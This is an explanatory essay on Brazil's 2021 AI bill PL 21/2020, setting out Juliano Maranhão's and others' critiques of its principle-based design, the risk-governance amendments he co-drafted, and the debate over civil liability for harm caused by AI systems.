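# Juliano Maranhão's critique of Brazil's 2021 artificial intelligence bill, PL 21/2020

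## The bill the Chamber passed and Maranhão's place in the debate

PL 21/2020 is a Brazilian bill on artificial intelligence (AI). The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, passed it on 29 September 2021 and sent it to the Senate the next day. Most of its ten articles set out aims, values and guidelines, leaving specific duties to later rules. Lawyers call this kind of statute principle-based.

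Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, is a critic of the bill in a narrow sense. His documented objection is that it lacked concrete duties for the people who build and run risky systems, and he made it by drafting extra articles with five co-authors. Those articles show what the six wanted in the law, but they include no reasons or overall verdict on the bill, so they don't show that Maranhão personally condemned it.

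*Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20* (Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues, 2023) proposes improvements to the bill's "substitutivo", a full redraft that replaces a bill's original wording during its passage. The year is that of the online copy. The text itself is undated, and the latest statute it cites is from June 2021. A small clue suggests that Maranhão and his five colleagues wrote it before the Chamber voted. They cite the bill's objectives as article 5, but in the passed text the objectives are article 3. If so, they were trying to improve a draft, and the Chamber then passed its text without their chapter on risk governance.

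### Maranhão's work and institutions

Maranhão came to AI regulation from logic and legal theory. *Juliano Souza Albuquerque Maranhão*, a profile on the site of São Paulo's research-funding agency, FAPESP, lists him as an associate professor at the university's law school, where he belongs to the department of philosophy and general theory of law. It also lists postdoctoral work in computer science at Utrecht in 2005 and a visiting professorship in Frankfurt from 2016 to 2019. He is president of Lawgorithm, an AI research association listed in BrCris, a Brazilian research database, as the Associação Lawgorithm de Pesquisa em Inteligência Artificial. Slides from a Senate seminar, *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Maranhão, 2024), also list him as director of a second institute, Legal Grounds.

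The clearest example of this research is *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao direito e o direito da inteligência artificial*, an article Maranhão wrote with two other Lawgorithm researchers (Maranhão, Florêncio and Almada, 2021). It compares two ways of making a computer handle legal questions. One is to write legal knowledge into the system by hand, as rules, precedents, and arguments that can defeat one another. The system can then show how it reached an answer, but hand-coding takes so much labour that few people use such systems. The other is machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past decisions.

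Their example of what goes wrong with machine learning is a system that predicted, with about 75% accuracy, when judges on American appeals courts would disagree. Its builders expected ideology to matter most, but the factors that correlated best were where the judges sat, how long their opinions were and how many precedents they cited. Courts have to justify their decisions, and none of these factors could serve as a legal justification. The three authors therefore want hybrid systems, in which machine learning extracts the arguments from legal texts and a logical model weighs them.

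The article also has a short passage on regulation, in which the three argue that principles written from the top down and presented as universal tend to be too generic to apply. They say such principles can end up as "ethics-washing", where vague principles take the place of rules that would protect people. They concede that general rules leave room for technology to develop and give a society time to get used to it before deciding how to regulate it. They prefer to work upwards from concrete cases, sector by sector, with one set of principles for medicine and another for law or commerce.

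The article never mentions PL 21/2020, and the journal accepted it in April 2021, more than five months before the vote. Its position on sectoral regulation was fairly close to the bill's design, which leaves much of the rule-making to sector bodies.

### From Bismarck's draft to the vote

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from the state of Ceará for the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), introduced the bill in early 2020. According to Krost's *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a regulação da inteligência artificial*, it had been with the Chamber's committee on science and technology since 12 February of that year. In *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Silva, Pita and Costa (2022) counted 28 bills touching on AI in Congress by the end of 2021, and PL 21/2020 was the only one that had passed one house and gone on to the other.

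The Chamber replaced Bismarck's text with a substitute written by Luisa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná and the bill's rapporteur (the member who reports on a bill and proposes changes). In the official heading, a bill establishing "principles, rights and duties" for the use of AI became one establishing "foundations, principles and guidelines" for its development and application.

The bill the Chamber passed also left out the power of federal, state and municipal authorities to request impact reports, which early versions had included, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's note *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021). The reports would have covered an AI system's life cycle, including the safeguards and measures against risk at each phase.

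According to a 2021 Senado Federal record, the Chamber handled the bill under urgency, a procedure that lets a bill skip much of the ordinary timetable. Staff of the Digital Front, a cross-party caucus on the digital economy, told Silva and colleagues that the Chamber wanted to get ahead of PL 872/2021, a Senate bill by Veneziano Vital do Rêgo that would have restricted AI more. If the Senate had approved that bill first, it could have become the basis for discussion and absorbed the other bills.

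Silva and colleagues openly criticize PL 21/2020 and stress the caucus's closeness to technology companies. They attribute Canziani's appointment as rapporteur to her becoming head of the caucus in October 2021, but that was after the vote. The explanation for the haste is more plausible because it comes from supporters of the bill, though they are unnamed.

*Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2021), the Chamber's own summary, records the order of events. The sitting opened with a motion to take the bill off the agenda. Canziani then delivered her report, and Leo de Brito of the Workers' Party (PT) argued that the text needed adjusting and spoke for a motion to postpone the debate by one sitting. The PT later withdrew its blocking motions. Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, reported that the party then voted in favour.

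The site quoted Canziani as arguing that her text borrowed the best of foreign experience. It took risk-based management from the European Union and its concepts of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She said that failing to pass the bill that day would hold back investment.

The substitute text passed by 413 votes to 15. The Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL) was the only party to oppose it. Its deputy Talíria Petrone objected that the Chamber had held too little discussion and too few public hearings.

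Deputies then voted separately on two amendments and rejected both. One would have required an impact study for high-risk AI. Accounts of the other differ. TozziniFreire says it concerned diversity measures by the public administration, while Congresso em Foco says it concerned ways for users to help prevent discrimination by AI programs.

On 30 September the Chamber forwarded the bill to Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate. It joined two other AI bills there, and in 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists that included Maranhão to help draft a replacement for all three, as Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* records.

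### The ten articles

The final wording is in the Câmara dos Deputados text dated 30 September 2021, which is available in English as the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020). Under Article 1, the bill sets out foundations and principles for developing and applying AI in Brazil, as well as guidelines for public authorities.

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that is based on a computational process and works from goals set by humans. By processing data, the system can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and it makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article lists machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods as example techniques. It excludes automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn in this way, which would include a simple payroll script.

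Article 3 lists seven objectives. The first is scientific and technological development, and the others include inclusive economic growth, Brazilian competitiveness, better public services and environmental protection.

Article 4 lists fifteen foundations, including free enterprise, human rights, non-discrimination, privacy, national defence and "freedom of business models" where it does not conflict with the law itself. The last is harmony with existing statutes, including the data protection law and the consumer code. Another is encouraging self-regulation through codes of conduct, which may count as an indication that a company complies. Under co-regulation, by contrast, industry writes the codes or certifies conduct, and a public authority approves and supervises them.

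The eight principles are in article 5:

- **Beneficial purpose:** AI systems should seek results that benefit humanity.
- **Human centrality:** respect for dignity, privacy, personal data and fundamental rights, where a system deals with matters concerning people.
- **Non-discrimination:** mitigating the possibility that someone uses a system for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends.
- **Search for neutrality:** a recommendation that developers and operators try to identify and reduce biases that conflict with existing law.
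- **Transparency:** a right to clear information in three situations. People may know that they are dealing directly with an AI system such as a chatbot, and they may know who operates it. Where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they may also know the general criteria that guide the system. Trade secrets and contrary legal provisions limit the right.
- **Security and prevention:** technical and organisational measures to manage risk over the system's life cycle, using means that are reasonable, available and economically viable.
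- **Responsible innovation:** those in the chain of development and operation document their internal management and answer for results, within the limits of their own participation.
- **Availability of data:** training an AI system on protected works does not infringe copyright, so long as it leaves the owner's normal exploitation of the work unaffected.

Under Article 6, authorities should write rules specific to AI only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law, and the competent body in each sector should write them. Intervention has to be proportionate to the concrete risk, which authorities weigh against the system's likely benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. They also have to consult the public and analyze the regulatory impact before adopting any new rule.

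Under the bill, the administration should encourage innovation in low-risk uses with flexible techniques. Where it finds high risk in a specific case, it may request information about safety measures, again subject to trade secrets. In AI law generally, a high-risk system carries extra duties because its use can seriously affect rights or safety. The bill uses the phrase "high risk" without defining it.

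Under the same article's liability guideline, future rules should be based on fault unless another law provides otherwise, so an injured person gets compensation only if the defendant acted with intent or negligence. In consumer relations, liability is strict, meaning the defendant pays whether or not there was fault, but only for the defendant's actual share in causing the harm. Under joint liability, by contrast, the injured person could claim the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. A separate paragraph makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for harm their agents cause to others, but lets them recover the money from an agent who acted with intent or fault.

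Article 7 sets nine guidelines for how federal, state and municipal governments promote and use AI. They cover research investment, compatible systems across public bodies, training for workers and teachers, international cooperation, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

Under article 8, the federal executive regulates how sector bodies apply the guidelines of articles 6 and 7. Those bodies are to monitor how operators manage risk in concrete cases, "establish rights, duties and responsibilities", and recognise self-regulatory institutions.

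Article 9 reserves lawmaking on AI to the federal level because it classes AI systems as informatics, a field that article 22 of the Constitution assigns to the Union. States had already begun to legislate. Silva and colleagues mention a 2021 law in Ceará, Bismarck's state, that requires human supervision of all AI systems.

Under article 10 the law would take effect 90 days after its official publication.

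## Does the bill oblige anyone to do anything?

A statute binds people by specifying who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. Most of PL 21/2020 is unclear on these points. Apart from its rules on compensation, the bill contains some rights to information, a loose duty to keep records, and instructions to public authorities, mostly to exercise restraint. Maranhão and two co-authors had already explained why a law of this kind might achieve little.

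### Why universal principles are hard to apply

In their 2021 article on AI and law, Maranhão and colleagues cite a study by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena that found at least 84 documents setting out principles or guidelines for AI, published by governments, international organisations, companies and non-profits. The documents overlap on transparency, non-discrimination, privacy and a few other values, but they differ on what those values mean and how to put them into practice.

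Non-discrimination illustrates the three authors' complaint that universal principles are too generic to apply. A diagnostic system may need to treat men and women differently to be accurate, while a bank that did the same with loans would probably be breaking the law. A developer can't tell from the principle alone which case applies. A company can also endorse non-discrimination without changing anything, which is the "ethics-washing" the authors worry about.

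They call principles necessary. They concede that general rules leave technology room to develop, and warn that fear of misuse can lead a society to use AI too little and lose its benefits. They want lawmakers to work out when a principle should become a legal rule and which legal instrument suits it. Their method, "reflective equilibrium", is to compare a general principle with concrete cases in one sector and adjust each until they fit. Brazil already had sector rules for its courts. In 2020 the National Council of Justice, which oversees them, issued a resolution with requirements on ethics, transparency and governance for judicial uses of AI.

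Even Pinheiro, a legislative consultant at the Chamber who defends the bill, partly agrees with this diagnosis. In *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal*, Pinheiro (2024) concludes that ethics alone cannot regulate AI, citing the researcher Hagendorff's comparison of 22 sets of ethical guidelines. Nearly all were based on the assumption that technical solutions existed for the problems they described, but only two explained any in detail.

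The article by Maranhão and his co-authors suggests a fair way to test the text the Chamber passed later in 2021, by looking for places where a principle has become a rule.

### Looking for duties in articles 5, 6 and 8

In the text that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate, article 5 consists largely of noun phrases: the "search for" beneficial results, "respect for" dignity, "use of" safety measures. "Must" appears in articles 6 and 8, where it mostly addresses public authorities. These are the provisions that come closest to duties:

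| Provision | Who | What | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 5, neutrality | Developers and operators | Try to identify and reduce unlawful bias (a recommendation) | No date | None |
| Art. 5, transparency | Not stated, presumably the operator | Inform people in three situations | No date | None |
| Art. 5, security | Not stated | Take reasonable, economically viable measures against risk | Throughout the life cycle | None |
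| Art. 5, responsible innovation | Those who develop and operate systems in use | Document internal management and answer for results | While the system is in use | None |
| Art. 6, high risk | Public administration | May request information about safety measures | After it finds high risk | None for refusing |
| Art. 8 | Sector bodies | Monitor risk management and establish duties | No date | None |

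The neutrality principle is the weakest of these. It is only a recommendation, so a company that never checks for bias does not violate the bill, although the bias itself may still violate other laws. The Chamber also weakened the non-discrimination principle. The original bill, reprinted in a 2021 technical note by the data protection research and teaching organisation Data Privacy Brasil, defined this principle as the "impossibility" of using systems for discriminatory ends. In the version the Chamber passed, the principle is to mitigate that possibility.

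Transparency is stronger, because the bill calls it a right. In a letter to the Senate's commission of jurists, the law firm TozziniFreire Advogados (2022) asked for the removal of two of its three parts, which the firm treated as specific obligations: the right to know who operates a system and the right to know the system's general criteria. The firm favours principles, so it probably wouldn't have asked for this if it thought the two rights had no effect. But the bill doesn't say who has to answer a request, how quickly, or where a person can complain.

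The bill clearly places the duty to document on the companies in the chain of development and operation. But it doesn't specify what the documents should contain, how long a company has to keep them or whether anyone outside the company may read them.

Article 6 limits what regulators can add by allowing rules specific to AI only when they are "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. On a generous reading, the bill's own principles become existing law once it is in force, so a regulator might argue that a specific rule is needed to give them effect.

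The bill lets an authority request information about safety measures once it has found high risk in a concrete case, but the authority may well need that information to find out whether the risk is high. The bill also sets no consequence for a company that declines to answer. Sector regulators may have stronger powers under their own statutes, but PL 21/2020 adds little to them.

Binding duties could eventually come from article 8, which gives sector bodies the job of establishing them. But those bodies would have to work within the limits of article 6 and follow federal regulations, for which article 8 sets no deadline. The bill could therefore be in force long before anyone wrote a duty under it.

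### What the original bill had required

The text could still have legal effect. For example, a judge could use its principles to interpret other statutes. Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2022) give the most careful argument that the bill was binding in *Nota técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*. They wrote the note in 2021 for a research centre on the judiciary at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university, but the views are their own, not FGV's.

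They distinguished coercion, the state's ability to compel people to follow a norm, from a sanction, the punishment for breaking it. A norm can be coercive without carrying a sanction. They therefore found the bill binding, since it imposed general duties on public and private actors.

Their subject, however, was Bismarck's original bill of sixteen articles, and their main evidence was its article 9, a list of duties for those who develop and operate AI. The list required them to:

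- disclose which institution was responsible for a system,
- give clear information about its criteria and procedures,
- make sure that its data complied with the data protection law,
- deploy it only after assessing its aims, benefits and risks, and shut it down if human control was no longer possible,
- answer for its decisions as the law provides,
- protect it continuously against cyberattacks.

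The Chamber's substitute has no such list. It keeps parts of the list among the principles of article 5, but drops the rules on assessment before deployment and on shutting down. So the best argument that the bill was binding relies on an article that the Chamber removed.

Salomão and colleagues found no penalties and no clear allocation of responsibility even in the original version of the bill. They contrasted the bill with the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI regulation, which set fines for the most serious breaches of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. They also found the bill's principles vague enough to cause disputes. For example, nobody had settled whether transparency meant an explanation that would satisfy a specialist or a layperson. They recommended penalties, further public consultation and a working group.

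Data Privacy Brasil was harsher about the same original text. It argued that the bill relied so heavily on principles that it lacked the coercive force people expect of a statute. Like Maranhão and his co-authors, it saw a place for principles. It thought they could guide developers while institutions matured, and it considered strict lists of permitted and prohibited practices inadequate too. It wanted a mixture of approaches, including a compulsory impact report before anyone deployed a high-risk system and a council with members from several sectors to support enforcement. It also wanted the law to say what an impact report should contain, because Brazil's data protection law had created such a report without a procedure, which it thought had led to legal uncertainty.

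Its proposed wording contains no fines, however. Of the two notes, only the one from FGV's researchers asks for penalties outright.

### What Maranhão and five others wanted to add

The amendments Maranhão co-drafted deal more with the duties than with their enforcement. He and his colleagues probably wrote them between June and September 2021, from a draft that still had the original bill's numbering.

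Their central article makes a system of risk governance a precondition for using, supplying or operating high-risk AI. It has eight elements:

1. Analyse impacts and map the risks of expected uses and possible misuse.
2. Govern the data for training, validation and testing, and control and prevent discriminatory bias.
3. Document how the system works and the decisions behind its construction, deployment and use.
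4. Record events automatically while the system operates.
5. Provide suitable interfaces between people and the machine, which auditors can check effectively.
6. Be open about the use of AI when a system interacts with people.
7. Make the system transparent in its decision-making and in the interpretation of its results.
8. Test for levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that suit the system's purpose.

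The measures apply from the system's first design until it is shut down. The technical documentation must exist before the system reaches the market or goes into service, and the company must keep it up to date. These rules specify what a company must document and when, two of the questions that article 5 leaves open.

The list closely resembles the duties in the European proposal, which the 2021 article had summarised in a footnote. Both cover risk, data, documentation, logs, information for users and accuracy. The European proposal also required human oversight. The amendments have no direct equivalent, though their item on interfaces comes closest.

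Under the amendments as written, a system would count as high-risk only if a law or a regulator designated it so, based on the risks to civil liberties and fundamental rights from its normal use or foreseeable misuse. The six drafters listed no high-risk systems themselves, so the duty to take the eight measures would have applied to nobody until some authority made a designation.

All other systems would need technical and organisational security measures suited to managing their risks. This is a lighter duty, but the Chamber's text imposes no such duty and only lists the matter among its principles.

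Industry would supply much of the detail. Operators of high-risk systems could write codes of conduct, alone or through sector organisations, and a "competent control authority" could recognise them. Accredited bodies could check compliance, and outside certifiers could award seals. Joining a validated code or holding a seal would give a company proof that it had taken the measures it covered. Under the bill as passed, codes may serve only as an indication of compliance. The amendments give them more weight, but also involve a public authority in validating them.

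The amendments also set conditions for a self-regulatory body, which the passed bill mentions but does not describe. Companies could form one, and the science ministry would recognise it if it ran a digital platform for complaints about abusive uses of AI. Independent analysts from consumer groups, the press, technology companies, universities and government, among others, would decide the complaints. The body would need its own ombudsman and would report to the ministry every six months. The amendments do not specify what action it could take against a company that lost a case.

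Another chapter promotes innovation. The science ministry, or an authority it chose, would advise small companies and set up regulatory sandboxes, each with a plan setting out its scope, duration and expected results. An authority would monitor the tests and judge whether the system was fit for the market. The bill would also direct money from existing public funds to AI research.

The amendments mainly lack enforcement. They contain no fines or other penalties. They give the science ministry several tasks but don't name the control authority that would approve codes and accredit supervisors. They also give affected people no right to have a decision explained, to contest it or to have a human review it. The six may have expected other parts of the substitute text to cover some of this, since they were drafting chapters to insert into it. The text the Chamber passed includes a right to some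 information but no penalties or central authority, so adding the chapters to it would have supplied only part of what was missing.

### A recruitment system under each text

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 5,000 applications for 100 management jobs. It buys a machine-learning system, trained on the chain's past hiring, that ranks the applications and rejects the lowest 4,000 before anyone reads them. Because the chain has mostly promoted men, the system has learned to rank women lower.

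Under the passed bill, the chain could start using the system without telling any authority, but it would have to document its internal management in some form. The bill would recommend that it look for unlawful bias. A rejected applicant would have no clear right to learn that software had sorted her application, because the rule on disclosing AI covers people who communicate directly with a system, and she only filled in a form. If she found out, she could ask who operated the system and, since discrimination in hiring is a plausible risk to fundamental rights, what general criteria it used. The chain could invoke trade secrets in response to the request for criteria.

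It is unclear which sector body would be responsible for a supermarket chain's hiring tool. If one took up the case and found the tool to be high-risk, it could ask what safety measures the chain had taken. The bill provides no fine and no power to order the chain to stop using the tool.

The applicant would probably do better under the data protection law, which already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing and ask for information about the criteria. But Congress upheld a veto of the rule that a human must carry out the review, as TozziniFreire Advogados points out.

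Under the amendments, the chain's duties depend on whether a law or regulator has designated recruitment systems as high-risk. If not, the chain needs only security measures, and the applicant is hardly better off. If so, before it rejects anyone, the chain has to map the risks, including the risk that managers treat the ranking as final. It has to examine the hiring records it used as training data, where the preference for men would probably come to light. It also has to test the system, document its design and keep logs, so that someone could later reconstruct why the chain rejected the applicant.

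If the chain skipped all this and launched anyway, it would be breaking a precondition in the law, and a court could consider that in a claim for damages. No regulator could fine it under the amendments, but the applicant could complain to the self-regulatory body, if companies had formed one. So the amendments would mostly help before launch, in companies willing to comply.

### The case for leaving specific duties out

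TozziniFreire Advogados defended the bill's approach. It argued that AI differs between industries, so a duty that suits one may obstruct another, and that detailed rules can soon become outdated as technology changes. It also argued that compulsory audits could expose trade secrets, which would discourage companies from developing AI. The firm wanted formal impact assessments to be optional. It saw no need for a new regulator, because existing bodies such as the central bank and the telecommunications, insurance and competition authorities could each deal with AI in their own field.

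The firm also argued that no system is perfect, so no company could comply with a law that required complete accuracy or freedom from bias. That is a good reason not to require guaranteed outcomes, but it isn't a good objection to the amendments. They require companies to control bias and to test whether a system is accurate enough for its purpose, which companies can do without building a perfect system.

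The argument about differences between industries is harder to dismiss, partly because Maranhão had made a version of it himself. The 2021 article favoured separate principles for medicine, law and commerce, yet the amendments impose the same eight measures on every high-risk system. Codes of conduct would reduce this uniformity, since the drafters wanted them to reflect each sector's characteristics. The measures are also mostly procedures, such as keeping logs and records, which apply across industries more easily than a definition of fairness does. Still, the amendments are more uniform than the article would lead readers to expect.

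Relying on existing regulators works well for a bank, which already has a supervisor that understands its business, but less well for the supermarket's hiring tool. TozziniFreire is also not quite consistent here. In one part of its letter it recommends sorting activities by risk and avoiding a sector-by-sector analysis, and in another it recommends regulation by sector.

Pinheiro defends the passed text on different grounds. He argues that good regulation of AI combines ethics that companies impose on themselves, self-regulation under public supervision, and traditional state intervention, and that the bill contains all three. He identifies the companies' own ethics with the codes of conduct, and supervised self-regulation with the recognised self-regulatory institutions. State intervention, in his view, is justified by the bill's principles when a use of AI departs from them, and also comes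 through the sector bodies that can establish duties under article 8.

This shows that the bill leaves room for binding rules, which critics can understate. But so far the third element only permits rules to be written later, under the restrictions of article 6. Pinheiro also draws on the theory of "smart regulation", in which governments, companies and third parties share the work and sanctions increase step by step when softer methods fail. PL 21/2020 has the softer methods but sets out no sanctions for companies that ignore them.

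## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

PL 21/2020 sets no fines, so people harmed by an AI system would mostly have to rely on claims for compensation. Article 6 has a general rule for such claims in item VI and special rules for consumers and public services in paragraphs 3 and 4. In 2022 the Senate's commission of jurists heard four specialists in civil liability. All four rejected the general rule, but most didn't want the bill to replace it with another.

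### The fault rule

Item VI would not decide any lawsuit directly. It guides the authorities that write liability rules for those who develop and operate AI systems. Under the text that the Câmara dos Deputados sent to the Senate, they would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Check whether another law already provides a different rule. If so, that rule stands.
2. Otherwise, make liability depend on fault.
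3. Consider how far each company actually took part, and which specific harm the rule should prevent or repair.
4. Consider how a company can show that it complied, through "reasonable efforts" in line with international standards and best market practice.

The exception in step 1 could be very large. Under article 927 of the Civil Code, anyone whose regular activity by its nature creates risks for others is already strictly liable. If running a particular AI system counts as such an activity, the fault rule does not apply. Item VI would probably harm victims most when a judge is unsure whether it counts, because the judge might take the item as a sign that Congress considered fault the normal rule for AI.

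Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, told the commission on 13 May 2022 that the clause made little sense even as a guideline (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). He argued that an ordinary statute can't usefully announce a preference for one kind of liability, because a later statute has to spell out the actual rule and can choose differently. That is right about Congress, but sector bodies would have to apply the guidelines when they write rules under article 8.

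The fault rule came in with the Chamber's substitute. Bismarck's original bill had no preference for fault.

### Consumers and public services

Paragraph 3 makes a company strictly liable to consumers only to the extent of its "actual participation" in the harm. It also requires compliance with the Consumer Code, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

Under article 14 of the Code, a service provider is strictly liable for harm from a defective service. Articles 7 and 25 make everyone who contributed to the harm jointly liable. Polla (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, takes this to include every supplier in the chain, even the software's developers.

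Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022), in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, treat paragraph 3 as a harmless repetition of the Code. Caitlin Mulholland of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro also told the commission that the Code would apply directly, as the bill recognised. On this reading, which is supported by article 4's reference to harmony with the Code, the limit could matter only when the companies settle what they owe each other.

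The limit can also be read as a cap on what a consumer can claim from each company. A company's lawyer could argue that the Code already provided for strict liability, so Congress must have meant the limit to change something. The first reading is more convincing, but the Chamber could have avoided the ambiguity by leaving the limit out.

Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto think paragraph 4, on public services, is also a repetition, in this case of the Constitution. Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies, warned the commission that some courts still require proof of fault when the state has failed to act. For example, if a public hospital's system failed to mark a patient as urgent, the hospital might argue that this was an omission.

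The fault rule would therefore matter most to people outside both exceptions, such as the woman whose job application the supermarket's software rejected.

### A loss of R$20,000

Suppose a bank buys a fraud filter from a software supplier. The filter wrongly freezes a customer's account on the day she has to pay for a flat, and she loses her deposit of R$20,000. A court finds that the bank caused 70% of the loss, because it ignored her calls, and the supplier 30%, because it had released a faulty update. The bank's share is R$14,000 and the supplier's is R$6,000.

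| Rule | What she has to show | If both can pay | If the supplier is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with liability divided by participation | Negligence by each company, harm and causation | R$20,000, by claiming from both | R$14,000 |
| Paragraph 3, read as a cap | Harm and each company's part in it | R$20,000, by claiming from both | R$14,000 |
| Consumer Code | A defective service that caused the harm | R$20,000 from either | R$20,000 from the bank |

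The amounts in the first row assume that she proves negligence by both companies. If she can prove it only against the bank, she gets R$14,000; if only against the supplier, R$6,000; and if against neither, nothing. The division also assumes that a future rule-maker has turned item VI's reference to participation into separate shares. Fault-based liability isn't always divided, since under article 942 of the Civil Code people who jointly cause harm are jointly liable.

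If paragraph 3 is read as a cap on each party's liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, but what she can recover from each party still depends on its share of the harm. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto point out that each party's contribution is hard to measure in a complex AI system. The bill doesn't settle who has to prove those contributions.

Under the Code, she can leave that dispute to the companies. The bank pays her R$20,000 and then tries to recover R$6,000 from the supplier. If the supplier is bankrupt, the bank bears the loss. This seems fairer, since the bank chose the supplier and could have insisted on insurance, while the customer probably didn't know the supplier existed.

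Strict liability doesn't guarantee that she wins. She still has to show that the filter caused her loss, and the companies can argue that it had no defect. Rosenvald expected suppliers to claim that a learning system had worked as designed but behaved unpredictably. He wanted courts to treat the lack of safeguards, such as an automatic shutdown, as a defect. Mulholland would also consider a system defective if nobody could explain its decision.

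### Critics of the fault rule and the case for existing law

Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto object mainly that victims could rarely prove fault. A victim has to find out who designed, trained and operated a system, and then show what one of them did wrong. Companies disclose little about how their systems work, and an ordinary person might not understand the information anyway. The two authors also find the clause vague about who counts as a responsible party.

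Maranhão's critique goes too far in saying that the bill's liability clause would almost exempt developers from paying for harm. As the critique acknowledges, paragraph 3 keeps strict liability for harm to consumers, who are probably a large share of the people AI systems can harm. The objection is much stronger for people the exceptions don't cover.

Maranhão's critique called for replacing the bill's liability clause with the wording of a rejected amendment by the deputy Bohn Gass. Under that wording, liability would depend on the type of AI, the risk it created, its autonomy from humans and the nature of the parties.

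The specialists at the hearing also disliked the fault rule. Schreiber compared a single rule for AI to a single rule for every technique in medicine. Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer and professor, contrasted a fully self-driving car with an app that recommends treatments to doctors. If the car crashed, courts would probably hold both the manufacturer and the owner strictly liable. A doctor using the app makes the final decision about treatment, so he or she would probably be liable only for fault, as independent professionals are under the Consumer Code.

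Rosenvald added that "fault-based" is unclear, because the law could presume fault and leave the company to disprove it. In *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*, submitted to the commission later that month, Fernandes (2022) also rejected the choice between fault and strict liability as a mistaken dichotomy.

When the moderators asked whether the bill should deal with civil liability, Schreiber answered "no way", Mulholland called the idea harmful and Sampaio called it reckless. They thought that the Civil Code, the Consumer Code and the Constitution already covered it, and that a general law on AI couldn't distinguish enough situations. Polla similarly argues that courts can adapt existing ideas about causation, such as those for harm with several causes, and warns against hastily creating separate liability regimes.

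This works well for the bank's customer but less well for the job applicant, who would have to persuade a judge that screening applications with AI is a risky activity under article 927. Mulholland admitted that courts have seldom applied that provision. Rosenvald saw the same uncertainty and was open to limiting judges' discretion with a list of high-risk activities that could change with the technology.

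The best argument for a fault rule is that a careful company shouldn't have to pay for harm it couldn't reasonably prevent, especially when its system does something minor, such as recommending films. A fault rule might also encourage companies to innovate. Mulholland replied that people had predicted strict liability would discourage innovation before the Consumer Code took effect, yet industry had kept developing. That is a reasonable reply, but neither side gave the commission figures on how liability rules affect AI companies.

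### Maranhão's record and the role of codes

Maranhão is not known to have commented publicly on the fault rule. He belonged to the commission but did not speak in the panel on liability. The day before, he moderated a discussion on the design of AI systems, which Senado Federal also transcribed. He asked whether general standards could work across different applications, citing two ISO standards, one on bias and one on governance, and an ethics certification programme run by the engineers' association IEEE.

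The amendments by Maranhão and colleagues contain no article on liability either, so it would be a mistake to count him as a critic or a supporter of the fault rule.

The codes of conduct and seals in the amendments could still affect a lawsuit. If the fault rule applied to the frozen account, a bank that held a seal for testing and record-keeping could use it as evidence of care. But the seal would prove only that the bank had a testing system, and its staff could still have been negligent when they ignored the customer's calls.

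The same measures could help the customer. If a regulator had designated fraud filters as high-risk, the bank would have to keep automatic logs, which might show when the filter failed and whether anyone noticed. If the bank had kept none, she could argue that it had broken the law and was therefore at fault. The amendments give her no right to see the logs, so she would probably need a court order to get them.

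Under strict liability, the bank would normally still have to pay, even if it had a seal. But Rosenvald wanted judges to distinguish careful companies from careless ones even then, and to reward those that did more than the rules required.

### From the commission's rule to the Senate's

In December 2022 the commission proposed a liability chapter, although most of its invited specialists had advised against one. Under its final report, published by the Senado Federal, suppliers and operators would have to repair in full any harm they cause, however autonomous the system. If the system poses a high or excessive risk, they would be strictly liable, each to the extent of its participation in the harm. For other systems fault would be presumed, so the supplier or operator would have to prove that it wasn't to blame.

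The commission said it wanted liability to be consistent with the rest of its draft, which imposed heavier duties on riskier systems. This was the collective position of its 18 appointed members, and it doesn't show what Maranhão personally thought.

The rule resembles a proposal that the European Parliament made in October 2020, which Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto describe. Both combined strict liability for high-risk systems with presumed fault for the rest. But the Parliament's proposal made several operators jointly liable and let the one who paid recover from the others according to their control over the risk. The commission instead tied strict liability to each party's participation, and its explanatory statement gives no reason.

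As a result, the problem with paragraph 3 could have recurred for people who aren't consumers. If the job applicant lost R$20,000 through a high-risk system and responsibility was split 70/30 between two companies, she might have to collect R$14,000 from one and R$6,000 from the other. The bank's customer would be better protected because, according to Polla, article 29 of the resulting bill, PL 2338/2023, applied the Consumer Code to consumer relations.

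The version the Senate passed in December 2024 dropped the automatic link between risk and liability. According to Polla's summary of its five articles on liability, consumer cases follow the Consumer Code and most others follow the Civil Code. In Civil Code cases, the choice between fault and strict liability depends on the system's autonomy and risk, the nature of the parties and any existing special rules. This approach is close to the Bohn Gass amendment that failed in 2021.

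A judge may also shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim lacks the means to prove her case or the way the system works makes it too difficult to prove. Companies that test AI in a regulatory sandbox are liable for harm their experiments cause to others. Liability rules in other statutes, such as the data protection law, continue to apply.

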